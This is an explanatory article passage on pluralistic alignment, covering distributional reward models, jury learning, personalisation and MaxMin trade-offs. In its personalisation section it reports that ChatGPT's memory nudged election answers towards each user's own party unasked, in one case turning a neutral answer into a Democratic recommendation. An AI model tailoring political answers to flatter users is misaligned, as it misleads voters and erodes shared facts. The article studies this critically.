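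P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. A reply that divides people gets a large σ, which moves the probabilities in all its comparisons closer to 50%. The reward model can learn this pattern from many comparisons, but not from a single pair of replies.

Suppose people's scores for a secular reply have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while their scores for a reply that mentions both faith and time have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The secular reply ranks higher by mean, but a cautious developer could instead rank replies by the score that only 1 per cent of people would fall below. That score is about −3.7 for the secular reply and −0.4 for the mixed one, so the mixed reply would rank higher.

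Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels that they had also used to study pooling. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the replies themselves rather than from hidden differences between judgements. The share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone and 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower combined share shows that the method detected the conflict between the two sets of labels, although nobody had specified that conflict in advance.

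They then scored the same pairs of jailbreak replies as before, using a version of the method that allows ranges of any shape:

| Scoring method | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled reward model | 25% | 68% |
| Mean of the estimated range | 32% | 66% |
| Bottom 1% of the estimated range | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the bottom of the estimated range, which penalises replies that divide people. Estimating the range didn't help by itself.

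This caution works better for harmful requests than for a grieving user. Any reply that mentions God may divide people, so a cautious chatbot might never mention God, even to someone who would find it comforting. The method also can't identify who would object, because it has no information about the annotators. The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from a social cleavage.

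### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, developers collect the labels first and then choose whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new example. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian members. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted judgements within each, and takes the median of those averages.

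The developer can use a different jury for each topic without collecting new labels. For example, a comment about religion could go to a jury with more religious members. The system can also find the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its decision, which shows how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

Jury learning needs more information about annotators than any of the other methods. It has to link each label to a person and record every trait that a developer might use to fill a jury seat. Gordon and colleagues warn that such records could leak, and that leaving out sensitive traits would make some juries impossible to form.

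Unlike most research in this area, their test used real people. In their dataset, 17,280 annotators rated the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. It includes their politics and whether religion is important to them, as well as their race, gender, age and education. The researchers trained three systems to predict individual ratings:

| System | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.90 |
| Uses annotators' group traits | 0.81 |
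| Uses group traits and each annotator's own ratings | 0.61 |

Group traits alone produced about a third of the total improvement, which fits other evidence that a person's past labels predict their choices better than their demographic group does. The full system's errors also differed less between groups. The pooled system's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.60 for the full system.

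Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate online communities to design juries. On average, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. The juries reversed about 14 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. The researchers also changed the prediction method, so some of the reversals may have come from better predictions rather than the different mix of people.

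A company could use the same design to score chatbot replies, although this experiment covered only toxicity. The jurors are also predictions, not people who have agreed to a decision. A developer can use the method to leave a group out as easily as to include it, so Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish the make-up of their juries.

### A different answer for each user

Personalisation avoids a compromise by giving different people different replies. A condolence message could mention faith for a religious user and leave it out for a secular one.

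Park and colleagues analyse two ways to keep preferences separate in training. In one, the system learns a common set of traits from everyone's labels and gives each person their own weights on those traits. For someone who never worked as an annotator, it can reuse the traits and learn only the weights. In the other, people with similar preferences share a reward model, which is less precise for each person but needs fewer labels from them.

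The annotator pool still matters in both approaches. The common traits come from the annotators' labels, so if few annotators cared about religious language, the system might not learn to recognise the kinds that religious users prefer.

Commercial chatbots can also personalise without any of this training, by using information from earlier conversations. In the test by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, for example, ChatGPT's memory moved its election answers slightly towards the user's own party. Every question was asked from each person's account twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

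Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory. On that scale, the preliminary figure of 0.10 standard deviations is a little less than a tenth of a point. The researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone, so the answers seem to have differed in what they emphasised.

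Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy asked whom to vote for. The answer without memory scored 0, while the one with memory recommended the Democrat and scored −3. A Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug costs asked the same question, and the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it.

These results show that personalisation can change political answers when nobody has asked for the change, but not whether users wanted it. In earlier research, both Democrats and Republicans rated neutral answers highest, so people may not prefer answers that lean towards their own party.

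Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) warn in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* that chatbots which infer people's traits could create echo chambers. The risk is greater for a question about tariffs than for a condolence message, because voters need some common facts to argue about. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help someone write a harassing message to a neighbour.

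### When protection becomes a veto

MaxMin gives the worst-off group the same protection whatever its size. Suppose one reply is worth 9 points to 98 per cent of people and 3 points to the rest, while another is worth 4 points to everyone. MaxMin selects the second reply. Each person in the majority loses five points so that each person in the minority can gain one, and average satisfaction falls from 8.9 to 4.

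A group that dislikes nearly every reply has even more influence, because it will remain the worst off whatever the chatbot does, and training will keep adjusting the chatbot to suit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about catering to people with extreme preferences applies here. Groups could also gain influence by exaggerating their dissatisfaction.

*Optimal Voting* (2026) proves a similar result in voting theory. It concerns the veto rule, under which each voter names the option they like least and the option with the fewest objections wins. Among rules that award points by rank, such as the Borda count, veto is best on average for the worst-off voter when there are many voters, so protecting that voter means giving most weight to what people reject.

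Developers can choose something between an average and a veto. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an objective with a weight for each person and a setting that controls how strongly it favours people who are badly served. A moderate setting favours them but still counts everyone else's losses. In one of the paper's examples, an extreme setting selects the max-min result whether or not the weights are equal.

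No calculation can show which setting is right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting by population, weighting groups equally, protecting the worst off and letting users choose express different moral priorities. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin takes a lot of resources because it requires several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

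### Groups that are too simple

A separate reward model for churchgoers still pools the labels of people who disagree. Differences between familiar American groups account for only about 1 to 3 per cent of disagreement on survey questions, so most of the disagreement would remain among the people whose labels each model pools. The largest faction of churchgoers could outweigh the others, and the chatbot would then be trained to follow that faction's preferences as if all churchgoers shared them.

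The choice of groups also determines who is protected. If a developer puts all religious Americans in one group, MaxMin can't detect that white evangelicals are badly served while other believers are content. Clustering people by the labels they give avoids stereotypes based on identity, but it may arbitrarily divide people who differ only by degree. Jury learning handles this better because it predicts each individual's labels and shows how much the members of a group vary.

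Simulated annotators hide these difficulties because the simulated groups usually wanted one clear thing, such as brevity, and their members rarely contradicted themselves. If two groups are the same size, and 85 per cent of one group's choices favour short replies while 85 per cent of the other's favour long ones, five labels place a person in the right group 97 per cent of the time. If both figures are 60 per cent, which is closer to how much real groups differ, five labels place a person correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

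Separating people correctly also helps less when the gaps between groups are small. Each group's reward model learns from fewer labels than a pooled model would, so its random errors grow, while the difference it is meant to preserve may be only a few points. Separate models are most likely to be worthwhile on subjects where groups strongly disagree and each group supplies many labels. For recipes and travel plans, pooling may well be more accurate for everyone.
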